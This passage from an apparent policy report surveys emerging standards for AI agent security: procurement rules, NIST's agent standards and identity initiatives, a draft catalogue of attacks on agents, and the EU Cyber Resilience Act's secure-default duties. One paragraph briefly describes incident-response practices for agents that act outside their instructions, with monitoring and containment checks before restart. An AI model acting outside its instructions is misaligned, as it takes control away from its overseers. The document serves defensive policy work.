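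Purchasing rules may protect only the buyers who set them. Card companies' rules put HTTPS on payment pages years before most other pages had it. The same thing could happen with agents. Enclawed's edition for regulated customers refuses a server that fails its checks, while its open edition warns the user and lets the host continue.

Buyers can also choose the wrong standard. Bucknall and colleagues report that governments in the United States and Europe once mandated OSI, the rival to the internet's protocols, but these mandates faded as the internet's protocols spread. A rule that describes the result, such as "the agent cannot send patient records to an unapproved address", would leave vendors free to change the method, and a buyer could test it.

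### What have governments and standards bodies produced?

NIST has published guidance and drafts on agents but no binding rules for tool standards. It launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. NIST asked for public comments on security by March and on identity by April, and planned meetings on barriers to adoption in particular industries.

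The identity work began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft in which NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, asked whether a practical demonstration would be useful. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the standards under consideration include MCP and OAuth, but the project would not initially cover outside agents from untrusted sources. NCCoE's web page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes it as potential. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI.) NIST staff have also begun a blog series on the subject, starting with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

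Two other documents deal with agent security more broadly. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and checking containment before restarting an agent. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. Buyers could use both documents when they write contracts, though neither requires a host to ask for approval or a tool author to sign anything.

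The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, have each started developing standards for AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues add that much of the International Organization for Standardization's work on AI is relevant, though it has not focused on agents.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, could affect defaults more directly. It requires companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to supply them with secure default settings. Most of its duties apply from December 2027, and it largely exempts open-source software that nobody sells. A commercial host that people install on their computers would probably be covered. The Act does not define a secure default for an agent, so regulators and standards bodies would still have to decide whether it includes a sandbox,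 an approval step or a limit on which tools the model can see.
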